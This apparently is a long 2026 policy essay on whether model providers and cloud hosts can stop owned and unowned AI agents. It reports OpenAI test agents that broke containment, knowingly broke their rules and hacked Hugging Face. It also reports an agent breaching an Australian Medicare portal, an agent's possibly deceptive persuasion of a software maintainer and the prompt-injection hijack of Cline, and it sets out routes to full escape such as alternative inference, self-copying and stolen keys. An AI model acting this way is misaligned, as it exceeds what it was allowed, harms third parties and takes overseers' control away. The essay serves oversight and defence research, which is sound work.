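METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is on public sale.

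The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Fortune (2026) described it as an attempt to cheat by obtaining the test's answers. However, according to METR's later account, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but believed that a second check would disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had no second check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

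The agents used the infrastructure of several organisations. They started in OpenAI's research environment, gained access to the internet, and took over a workspace that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. They used this workspace as a staging post. OpenAI also found that they had stored material in somebody's account at another company, which it does not name. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

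OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, and it had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity by ExploitGym agents. OpenAI's on-call staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
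| 11 July | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. The reason is unknown. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents and contacts Modal, which closes off the rented workspace. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
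| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the Hugging Face attack and blocks ExploitGym. |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and inference with the research model. |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. So OpenAI had the power to act but did not recognize that it needed to. Its staff had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

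This fits METR's finding from the spring. The agents could not withstand a determined shutdown, and OpenAI blocked the test within about a day of the alert on 19 July. But the finding depends on somebody knowing that there is something to shut down. For the worst three days of the attack, the defence was left to Hugging Face, which had no authority over the agents and could only secure its own systems.

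Closing those access routes protected Hugging Face but did not shut down the agents. One agent detected that its access had failed and planned to wait until the service recovered. On 19 July, other agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud environment.

METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact unpublished information, though METR reports that every redaction important to its conclusions was disclosed. Three investigators had six days on site to examine some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since the investigators could trace messages back to the agents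 that wrote them. Conclusions about motive are less certain because they depend partly on one AI system's interpretation of another's reasoning.

### The breach of an Australian government website

A second case happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

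The agent retrieved public and non-public material and wrote files to the server. OpenAI told ABC News that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

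The slow response matters more to the question of ownership than the damage does. OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI has since admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

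Having an owner did not prevent or interrupt this breach, but it helped afterwards because OpenAI had kept searchable records of what its agents did. In the published timeline, Services Australia started investigating only after OpenAI's email, nearly three months after the breach. If an unowned agent had done the same thing, nobody would have had those records or sent that email, and the breach might still be unknown.

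### Breaking out, breaking in and full escape

News reports often call all such events escapes, but Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes four kinds. On a plain reading of Sourbut's terms, an agent *breaks out* when it gets past the limits of the environment its operator put it in, and *breaks in* when it enters a system that belongs to somebody else. *Full escape* means it keeps running where its operator cannot shut it down. *Infiltration* means it establishes itself inside another organisation and works from there.

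Breaking out and breaking in have both occurred, and an agent can do one without the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both. The agent in the Australian case broke in, but OpenAI was already using it for research on the internet, so it did not need to break out first. Agents at Meta and at Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K3 model, have also broken out of containment, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Security specialists told Axios that such breakouts were not new to them. They were more surprised that AI laboratories lacked the internal controls to detect one in real time.

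There is no confirmed case of full escape. During the July attack, the agents' code ran on machines belonging to Hugging Face and to Modal's customer, but the models directing it were still running at OpenAI. Ending inference was therefore decisive. Any code left on an outside server could still have done harm, but without a model to plan its next step.

To escape fully, the agents would have needed another source of inference. They could have copied the research model to outside hardware, connected their software to an open-weight model, or used a stolen key to someone's account with a model provider. They would also have needed a reason to escape. Their goal was to pass a test that OpenAI was running, and leaving OpenAI would not have helped them pass.

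That second obstacle offers only limited reassurance. An agent with a long-running task, such as managing an online business, might use a backup server to do its job more reliably, even if it has no goal of escaping its owner's control. It could then end up running where its owner can't reach it.

### Agents that come in from outside

The third route starts outside the organisation. An outsider's agent may enter a company's systems, an attacker may take control of an agent the company already has, or an employee may bring an agent to work.

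Hugging Face experienced the first of these. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the company disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. It credited its own AI-based defences with much of the detection. By then the agents had reached Hugging Face's source code and obtained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. This was infiltration in a meaningful sense, though it lasted only about two days.

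An agent can also try to gain access by winning someone's trust. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access during cybersecurity exercises. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But according to Scientific American, the institute called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

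Such behaviour was uncommon in the tests. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope, all in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) describes one case in which an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left there. Later agents found the instructions and used them. An account can therefore remain usable after the agent that opened it has stopped running, and another agent can take it over without a human arranging it.

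*Rogue AI*, a blog post by the commentator Furze, mentions a less certain case, in which a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. This is a lead to follow up rather than solid evidence. If the account is accurate, somebody presumably started the swarm. Until an investigator identifies that person, the agents count as unowned, and the government has nobody to ask to stop them.

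After a takeover, a company's agent is still an enterprise agent, but it works for somebody else until the company notices. This happened to the coding assistant Cline after an attacker fed it hidden instructions. A company whose agent has been hijacked still pays for it, is still likely to be blamed for the damage and can still revoke its credentials. To a cloud host, the agent looks the same as before because it is using the same account.

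Personal agents at work are probably the most common form of this third route, although nobody has a good count. Token Security estimates that OpenClaw is in use at 22% of its customers, but the company sells security products, and its customers are not a random sample of employers. The estimate also counts organisations rather than people, so a bank where one employee has installed OpenClaw counts as much as a start-up where everybody has.

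Control over a personal agent is split between the person who runs it and their employer. Suppose a saleswoman runs OpenClaw on her home computer and connects it to her work email and her employer's customer database. She can stop the program but may not know what her employer would forbid. Her employer can close her work accounts but can't see or stop the program, and may think she is reading the customer records herself.

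Her own control may be weaker than she thinks, too. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email after it compressed its memory to make room and lost her instruction to ask first. An employer that relied on staff to instruct their agents carefully would be exposed to the same failure.

If the saleswoman resigns, closing her login also cuts off her agent. In that respect, a personal agent can be easier to deal with than the analyst's invoice agent, which has its own credentials and remains after the analyst leaves. But if the saleswoman gave her agent a separate key to the database, that key may still work after her login closes. The company would then have an outsider's agent in its systems without knowing it.

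### Had any of these agents lost their owner?

Several experts objected to calling the system "rogue" after the attack on Hugging Face. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that it had pursued its assigned goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that it had not run amok. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reports the same view from other experts.

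They are right about the goal, but METR's later findings complicate the claim that the agents simply did as they were told. OpenAI clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The agents discussed that restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They kept the assigned goal but knowingly broke a rule about how to reach it. Schneier reaches a milder conclusion about the British tests. After reading the exact prompt, he thought the models had found loopholes in the rules, "like a genie".

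Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" when giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her view is compatible with the experts' objection, because an agent can do serious harm without a goal of its own. Hugging Face had to rebuild its defences regardless of what the intruders were trying to achieve.

The objection is stronger on ownership. OpenAI owned the agents throughout, so they were always enterprise agents. Hugging Face eventually had a company to deal with, and Albanese could call OpenAI's chief executive to complain. Neither would have been possible with an unowned agent.

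Until 20 July, however, Hugging Face's investigators had only found traces that pointed to an OpenAI server, and nobody had confirmed whose agents they were. For a week after the lockout, the company was dealing with intruders whose owner had not been identified, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were intruders. An agent that has an owner can therefore seem unowned to the people dealing with it until someone identifies that owner.

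Hugging Face revoked the agents' access without having to settle that question. It would have done the same to an unowned agent, and in either case the agent would have kept running elsewhere. Only OpenAI could cut off the inference, both as the agents' owner and as the company that ran their model. If an unowned agent bought its inference from a commercial provider, that provider could still cut it off, even with no owner to act.

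## Do controls at model providers reach both?

A model provider can stop any agent that uses its model by refusing the next request. Unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack, the provider usually doesn't own the agent, so it has to judge the agent from the text of its requests and the account that pays for them.

### One request, from access key to suspension

Suppose an insurer runs its claims agent on a commercial model. The insurer's staff open an account with the provider, enter billing details and create an *access key*, a long secret string also called an API key. The agent's harness sends the key with every request, and anyone else who gets the key can normally use the account.

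A customer then claims for a burst pipe. The harness sends the provider the key, the agent's instructions, a list of its tools and the text of the claim. The provider's servers find the key's account, check that it is active and within its usage limits, and run the model. The model outputs a request to look up the customer's policy. The harness looks it up and sends the whole conversation again with the policy added, because the model itself retains nothing between requests. After ten rounds, the provider has received most of the claim's history.

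The provider normally logs the account, the time and the amount of text, and often the text itself. It also runs automated checks for misuse. A *classifier* scores text for signs of misuse, such as an attempted hack, while a *probe* looks for similar signs in the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses both on its Claude models.

A high score can block one answer or lead a person to examine the account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, warnings also come from the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it "where the evidence allows" and ban the accounts involved. Because they can ban an account without knowing who controls it, the procedure can also be used against an unowned agent, which may have nobody to identify.

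After a ban, the agent's next request returns an error. The harness can keep trying, but it has no model to choose its next action.

### What the provider cannot see

If the model's output is an instruction to pay the customer £9,000, the provider can't tell whether a pipe really burst, whether the insurer allows the agent to pay that much, or whether an employee will review the payment first. The provider knows about the agent's tools and their results only from what the harness sends, which can be false. An attacker can describe a hospital's live database as a practice system, and the request will look much like one from a security team that really is practising.

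The lasting record of what an agent did may also be outside the model provider's systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on a customer's own computer while the model runs at Anthropic. Bollinger and colleagues note that when an agent operates a computer in this way, the customer's side stores the screenshots, keystrokes and files.

These gaps matter most for an enterprise agent that harms its own company through actions it has permission to take, as Kiro did at Amazon. The provider has more evidence of harm when an unowned agent writes fraudulent emails or probes a stranger's server, because the harm is visible in the text. But nothing in an ordinary request shows whether anyone still answers for the agent, so one that quietly sells hiking maps looks the same with or without an owner.

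### The inference-chokepoint argument

Bollinger and colleagues call inference a chokepoint because of the hardware it requires. Running a frontier model (one of the most capable available) takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and some designs take 72 or more. Few companies run such clusters at scale, so an agent that relies on a frontier model has to send every step of its reasoning to one of them, though it may disguise its purpose.

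There is less evidence for this than the paper's wording suggests. Only four of its 14 interviews inform the chapter on infrastructure. One of those four, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", and the paper adopts that judgement as a main finding. The paper also discusses monitoring by outside investigators, who would see which machines connect to a provider's addresses but not the encrypted contents. A provider can read the requests, so the argument supports monitoring by providers better than monitoring by outsiders.

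How much anyone can see of an agent depends on where it runs. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four types of deployment and describe what an outsider could observe in each. The last column of the table below adds what each type means for a model provider.

| Deployment type | How it works | What an outsider can see | What the model provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise agent | A company runs the agent in its own cloud environment and calls a commercial model | Almost nothing, unless the company leaks data | The company's account and requests, within the limits of the contract |
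| Agent built into bought software | A vendor runs one agent service for many client companies | The vendor's general security and any published list of software components | The vendor's account, but perhaps not which client a request serves |
| Hybrid agent | The harness, tools and files are on the user's machine, and the model is in the cloud | Connections to the provider's addresses | The account and the text of each request |
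| Fully local agent | The harness and an open-weight model run on the operator's hardware | Close to nothing | Nothing |

A company can use any of these arrangements. An unowned agent would most plausibly be hybrid or fully local, so a provider is most likely to encounter both enterprise and unowned agents in the hybrid arrangement.

Model providers can encounter an agent's traffic more easily than they can identify it. Bollinger and colleagues concede that so many legitimate developers now use frontier models that traffic volume alone is little help in spotting an agent. Only unusual scale or timing stands out. A software engineer they interviewed thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended treating agents like human attackers. The security engineer who had found automatic alarms unreliable said that human-written signatures of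 known attacks had worked better.

Both comments favour a provider over an outside observer, because a provider can compare the text of requests with known attack methods. A provider might also notice changes in how an agent works. A machine learning engineer suggested looking for coding agents that save less of their work while running code continuously. A company could see that shift in its internal logs, and a provider could probably see some of it in the tool requests, but nobody has shown that the shift distinguishes rogue agents from busy ones.

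The claim that few companies offer inference on capable models is also weaker than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one independent inference company processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Such a company can suspend accounts, so it is a control point too, but a ban at one laboratory has less effect when more companies can supply a usable model.

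### Accounts that Anthropic found and banned

The best public evidence that a provider can recognise harmful use comes from Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period. Anthropic says it chose cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly.

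Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, links cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen and reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in each.

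These reports show that a provider can find some serious misuse and act on it. They can't show what share of misuse the provider finds, because nobody knows how many harmful accounts it missed. Anthropic also selected the September cases as its most notable and novel, so they are weak evidence of how well the checks handle routine misuse.

People directed the operations, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agents that nobody directs. Still, much of the work was automated. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that AI enabled most of the operations "via direct execution or orchestration". A classifier that detects attempts to steal passwords responds to the attempt itself, so it should work equally well if no person ordered the attempt. It should also work on an enterprise agent that starts attacking other companies' systems.

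Identifying who is behind an operation is getting harder. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign, because AI lets a lone attacker work at a level once associated with governments. This complicates prosecution, but a model provider can still ban the account.

Model providers may be slow to recognize the agents behind an attack. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, even though it was both their owner and their provider and had the records it needed. An ordinary provider with millions of unfamiliar customers would have less context.

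### Accounts that reveal little about the agent

A customer can have legitimate reasons to hide an agent's activity from a model provider. A hospital, for example, may not want the provider to keep text about its patients. Some providers let such customers turn off logging and will also delete retained records on request, according to Bollinger and colleagues. The provider can still do some monitoring, because a classifier can score text as it passes without storing it. But if the hospital's agent turns out to have been misbehaving for a month, the provider will have no old requests to examine, and only the hospital might have kept them.

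Resellers and routers create a different gap. A *router* forwards requests to many companies' models through a single account, so a model's developer may see only the router as its customer. The developer could ask the router to cut off a user, but that works only if the router tracks its users and cooperates. Qu and colleagues found model services that accept cryptocurrency, including a router, and Bollinger and colleagues write that people can currently buy inference under a pseudonym. An unowned agent could buy inference either way without showing a passport or a company registration.

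A refusal can also be easy to bypass. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a marketplace that offers 144 models, including mainstream commercial models and others modified to refuse less. If a mainstream model declines a request, the customer can use the same account to send it to another model. The marketplace could still suspend the customer, but the developer of the first model has no control over the second.

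Identity checks at routers and resellers would make it harder for an unowned agent to get access and easier to trace any hidden operator. They would add little for an enterprise agent, because the company using it has usually identified itself already. There, it would help more if the provider and the customer agreed on a contact who can stop a particular agent at any hour. A badly chosen contact can delay the response, as when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an inbox meant for public security tips.

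### Stolen access keys

A stolen key can make an outsider's agent look like a paying enterprise. CyberScoop reports that a lone hacktivist in Anthropic's September cases targeted European political parties through stolen API keys. If an unowned agent obtained an insurer's key, the provider would see requests from a familiar business with a good payment record. The insurer would pay for the agent's requests and might not notice until the next bill.

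To the provider, this would look much like the insurer's own agent misbehaving. Suspending the account would stop the intruder, but it would also stop every agent the insurer runs. Even though the intruding agent has no owner, the provider can contact the insurer as the account's owner. The insurer can then say that the requests aren't its own and cancel the key.

Securing the key protects against both kinds of agent. Suppose the claims agent has its own key, which expires after an hour, has a spending limit and works only from the insurer's servers. An unowned agent that steals the key can't use it from anywhere else. If the claims agent copies itself to an outside server, the key won't work there either. The provider enforces the same rule in both cases without having to identify which kind of agent sent the request.

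A short lifetime also limits the value of keys stolen in bulk. In another case that CyberScoop describes, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 corporate customers' environments in 34 hours. Those tokens gave access to cloud systems rather than specifically to models, but model keys can be stolen in the same way. Most keys with a one-hour life would have expired before the thieves finished, but thieves who still controlled the system that issues the keys could have requested new ones.

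The customer usually has to set most of these restrictions, and a hurried developer may give ten agents the same permanent key. A provider could instead give each agent a separate, short-lived key by default. This would help protect the insurer, as well as strangers who might be attacked with a stolen key. It would not stop an agent that stays on the insurer's servers and misuses the key it was issued, or an unowned agent that opens its own account.

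### Suspending an agent with an owner and one without

The four questions from the start give different answers for the two kinds, even when the agents use the same model.

Unowned agents and enterprise agents differ little in how much they depend on model providers, although enterprise agents may be slower to switch models because the company has usually signed a contract and tested its agent on a particular model.

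Whether a model provider notices an agent depends more on the type of harm the agent does than on whether anyone owns it. A provider has a reasonable chance of noticing either kind of agent if it attacks a bank, but little chance of noticing an enterprise agent that approves bad claims within its permissions, or an unowned agent whose only suspicious behavior is that it keeps running.

The provider has the same technical power over both kinds of agent, but different reasons to hesitate. If it wrongly suspends a hospital's account, appointments and prescriptions may stop, and the provider may lose a large customer. It can reduce that risk by suspending only that agent's key and calling the hospital. An unowned agent's account is probably small, and nobody will complain if the provider closes it, but there is also nobody to correct the provider if it has misunderstood what the agent is doing.

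Enterprise and unowned agents differ most clearly in their ability to switch model providers, so a suspension would probably stop an enterprise agent for longer. An insurer's claims agent, for example, can't normally open an account with another provider or change its own harness. Its suspension holds until an employee investigates, and the employee has a reason to find the fault before reconnecting the agent. An unowned agent with its own money and control of its harness could switch to another provider and continue.

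### Open-weight models as a replacement

An agent that can run an open-weight model itself doesn't need another company to serve it. How much capability it loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models trail frontier models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model scored 337, a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Using a different index, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two measures agree fairly well, although Raschka notes that laboratories may reach these scores earlier with private models.

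The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model matched the level the best closed models had reached half a year or more earlier. Despite this lag, an open-weight model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack, in a test summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

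These comparisons use the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes one released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. To use it, an agent would need specialised hardware, rented computing or a company that already hosts it, and the last two are again control points.

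A model with eight billion parameters needs about four gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a laptop, but it is much weaker. The software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called the reasoning of models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "extremely limited". So an agent can't yet easily use a model close to the frontier without relying on an outside service.

Running a model locally also removes the provider's checks, and often someone else has already removed the model's safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which Bollinger and colleagues cite, surveyed 8,608 modified model collections. In tests of 20 representative modified models, it found a sharp rise in compliance with requests such as those for election disinformation or help with crimes. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily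 as others with 70 billion. More than half of the models surveyed used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

The headline count may include models that have nothing to do with crime, because Sokhansanj searched for keywords that included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "uncensored". The download totals count a person several times if that person downloads a model to several machines. The tests measured whether a model would answer a harmful request, not whether it could run an agent for a week, and a small model may answer a request for help with fraud but fail to carry out a long plan.

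10a Labs later used an AI classifier to remove false matches from a similar search of Hugging Face. It still found 3,471 original models with their safety training removed and 8,164 compressed copies, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The copies are in different formats and under different accounts, so removing an original leaves them available. The most common sizes were three to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

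Running a local model is less likely to put an enterprise agent beyond control, because the agent still has an owner who can take on the provider's role. A bank may run a local model to keep its data private, for example, and can then log every request, run its own classifier and stop the model itself, though it loses the outside check a provider would give.

### Could an agent outlast its provider?

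In the March 2026 post *Personality Self-Replicators*, a writer called eggsyntax described an agent that might spread without having a model of its own. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in about 50 kilobytes of text, which holds its instructions and personality. The rest of the software is free to download. To reproduce, such an agent needs to copy a few small files to a server, install the public software and start it. Copying a large model would mean moving perhaps a terabyte of data, often past a laboratory's security.

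The copies still need inference, but people disagree about whether model providers could stop them by refusing to supply it. Those who doubt it point out that the agent's identity is in its files, so it can switch between companies' models, or use an open-weight model if every provider refuses it. There might also be many copies with slightly different instructions. A ban would remove the ones that depended on a single provider and leave those that could switch, which would then produce the next copies. A partial ban could therefore make the remaining agents harder to stop, much as an incomplete course of antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria.

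The reply is that the first such agents would have to buy from a small number of companies, because when eggsyntax wrote, few companies offered models sophisticated enough to keep an agent running for long. Those companies could act together while the agents were still few and similar. eggsyntax accepts that this would get harder as open-weight models improved, and suggests that providers work out in advance how to detect and block these agents. Detection may be difficult, since an agent could split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless.

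The two sides mostly agree about the long run. They disagree about whether providers would have useful time to act, which depends on whether a good enough replacement already exists when the ban comes.

Since March, the evidence on that point has weakened the case for provider controls. By December, the best open-weight model had reached a level that closed models first reached in early September. That was well above the level of any model on sale when eggsyntax wrote. For long tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so at any given time a closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. If the best models of March could sustain such an agent, large open-weight models probably can now.

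Controls at model providers can still reach some agents, because an agent that needs one of those large models has to find a company to host it or hardware to run it on. Providers now include independent inference companies as well as the few frontier laboratories, so an agreement among the laboratories alone would leave out much of the supply.

Testing agents directly would settle more than comparing more scores. eggsyntax proposes measuring whether an agent can set up and fund its own hosting, keep itself running for a week and make further copies, and how often it tries to do so unprompted. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, already includes tests of agents that copy themselves without copying their model. Models at that time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the separate steps. Those results are now too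 old to settle the question.

None of these tests measures what happens when a provider cuts off an agent's access. Researchers could run agents on a frontier model in a sealed environment, cut off their access without warning, and leave them the choices real agents would have: another commercial provider, a large hosted open-weight model, or a small model on their own machines. They could then measure how long the agents took to resume and whether they could still earn enough to pay their costs a month later. If most agents failed on everything except a frontier model, early action by a few laboratories would work. If they recovered within an hour on a hosted open-weight model, the laboratories would need the hosts to join them. If they could carry on with a small local model, no provider could stop them by cutting off access.

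## Do controls at cloud providers reach both?

An agent that loses its model provider can look for another as long as its harness is still running. If the harness is on a rented server, the cloud host can shut it down and lock the agent's files, including its memory and any passwords or wallet keys stored there. Suspension by the host therefore takes more from an agent than losing its model provider does, unless the agent has kept a copy elsewhere.

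### From sign-up to suspension

When the agent that sells hiking maps rents a server, the host typically asks for an email address, a phone number and a payment method. The host may compare these with the details of accounts it has closed. Many hosts also limit new customers to a few small servers until they have paid some bills. This limit mainly protects against fraud, but it would also slow an agent that tried to start fifty copies of itself on its first day.

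Because the host measures what each account uses for billing, it can also see when a customer with one small server suddenly orders ten machines with graphics processors, and it can hold the order until somebody confirms it. If the payments stop, the host eventually shuts the server down, whether or not anyone owns the agent.

A host often learns more from victims' complaints than from its own measurements. If a server starts guessing passwords at a bank, the bank can trace the traffic to an internet address and complain to the host that controls it. The host looks up which customer was using the address, forwards the complaint and sets a deadline for a reply. If nobody replies, or if the harm is urgent, the host can disconnect the server or suspend the account. Disconnecting the server first preserves its contents for investigators.

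The host can do all this without knowing that an AI agent is involved, but it needs some outward sign of trouble. Agents that misuse valid permissions, as in the AWS outage, rarely produce one.

### An account with a customer behind it and one without

If the password guessing comes from the insurer's account, the host has a contract, a billing contact and probably a phone number for the insurer's security team. It also has good reason to call first, because suspending the account could take down the insurer's website along with the agent. The insurer can switch off only the server involved, find out whether its own agent or an intruder was responsible, and fix the cause.

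An account that an unowned agent opened may contain only an email address and a prepaid balance. If the host sends its complaint to that address, it may get an answer, because a language model can easily write an apology, promise to fix the problem and ask for more time. A host that treats any reply as evidence of a responsible customer could therefore give the agent time to move. A call to a person whose identity the host has checked would be harder to fake.

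Like a model provider, a cloud provider can decide more easily to suspend an unowned agent's account than an enterprise agent's, but the suspension achieves less because the unowned agent may already have a copy with the same fault on another host.

A cap on the number of servers would restrain both an unowned agent that was copying itself and an insurer's agent that kept ordering machines because of a programming error. The host could enforce it without contacting anyone. For self-sovereign agents, Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts look for unusual patterns in automated server rentals, and the same check could catch a company's agent. False alarms would be common, since many companies already use software that adds servers when their websites get busy. A company can tell its host what range is normal, which makes the check more useful for accounts that have an owner.

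### What the law requires hosts to check

An identity check at cloud hosts, like one at model providers, would mainly hinder unowned agents. To pass it, such an agent would need a stolen identity or a person willing to lend one.

The United States has been working towards such a check since 19 January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. On 29 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

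Under the proposed rule, American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records, according to the law firm Baker Botts. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal's definition of a cloud product, quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), covers processing, storage and networks on which customers can run software of their choice, and includes free trials. An agent's small rented server would therefore count. According to Mondaq, providers would have one year to set up their checks once the rule became final.

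There is no sign that the Commerce Department's proposed rule has become final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. In the first half of 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as unpublished. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the parts of the rule about resellers and AI training.

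Even if the rule took effect, an agent could avoid it by renting from a host with no American connection or by posing convincingly as an American customer. The reports on AI training would not help much either, because an agent can run for years without training a model.

A newer rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does apply to remote computing, but to far larger customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to certain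 foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of computing power. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while an agent running a mid-sized open-weight model might need only two. The rule will push data centres to learn where their biggest customers are based, but it doesn't require them to find out who is renting an ordinary server. The unfinished 2024 proposal is the only one of the two measures that would.

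### When copies start faster than hosts remove them

Suspending one server matters less if the agent can start others. Under Qu and colleagues' condition, λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>, the population persists as long as new copies start faster than operators remove them, even if no copy lasts long.

If an agent has 1,000 copies and each day starts new ones equal to 10% of its current population, whether that population grows depends on how many existing copies the hosts remove.

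| Copies removed each day | Daily change | After 35 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +2% | About 2,000 | About 1.4 million |
| 12% | −2% | About 490 | Fewer than one |

If hosts find 8% of the copies each day, the population doubles in about 35 days. At 12%, it halves in about the same time. The hosts miss the great majority of copies in both cases, but finding four more in every hundred turns growth into decline. Partial coverage is therefore much more valuable against a population that copies itself than against separate agents, where catching 12% leaves the other 88%.

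Identity checks and limits on new accounts affect how fast new copies appear. If they cut that rate from 10% to 7% a day, removing 8% of copies a day would be enough to shrink the total.

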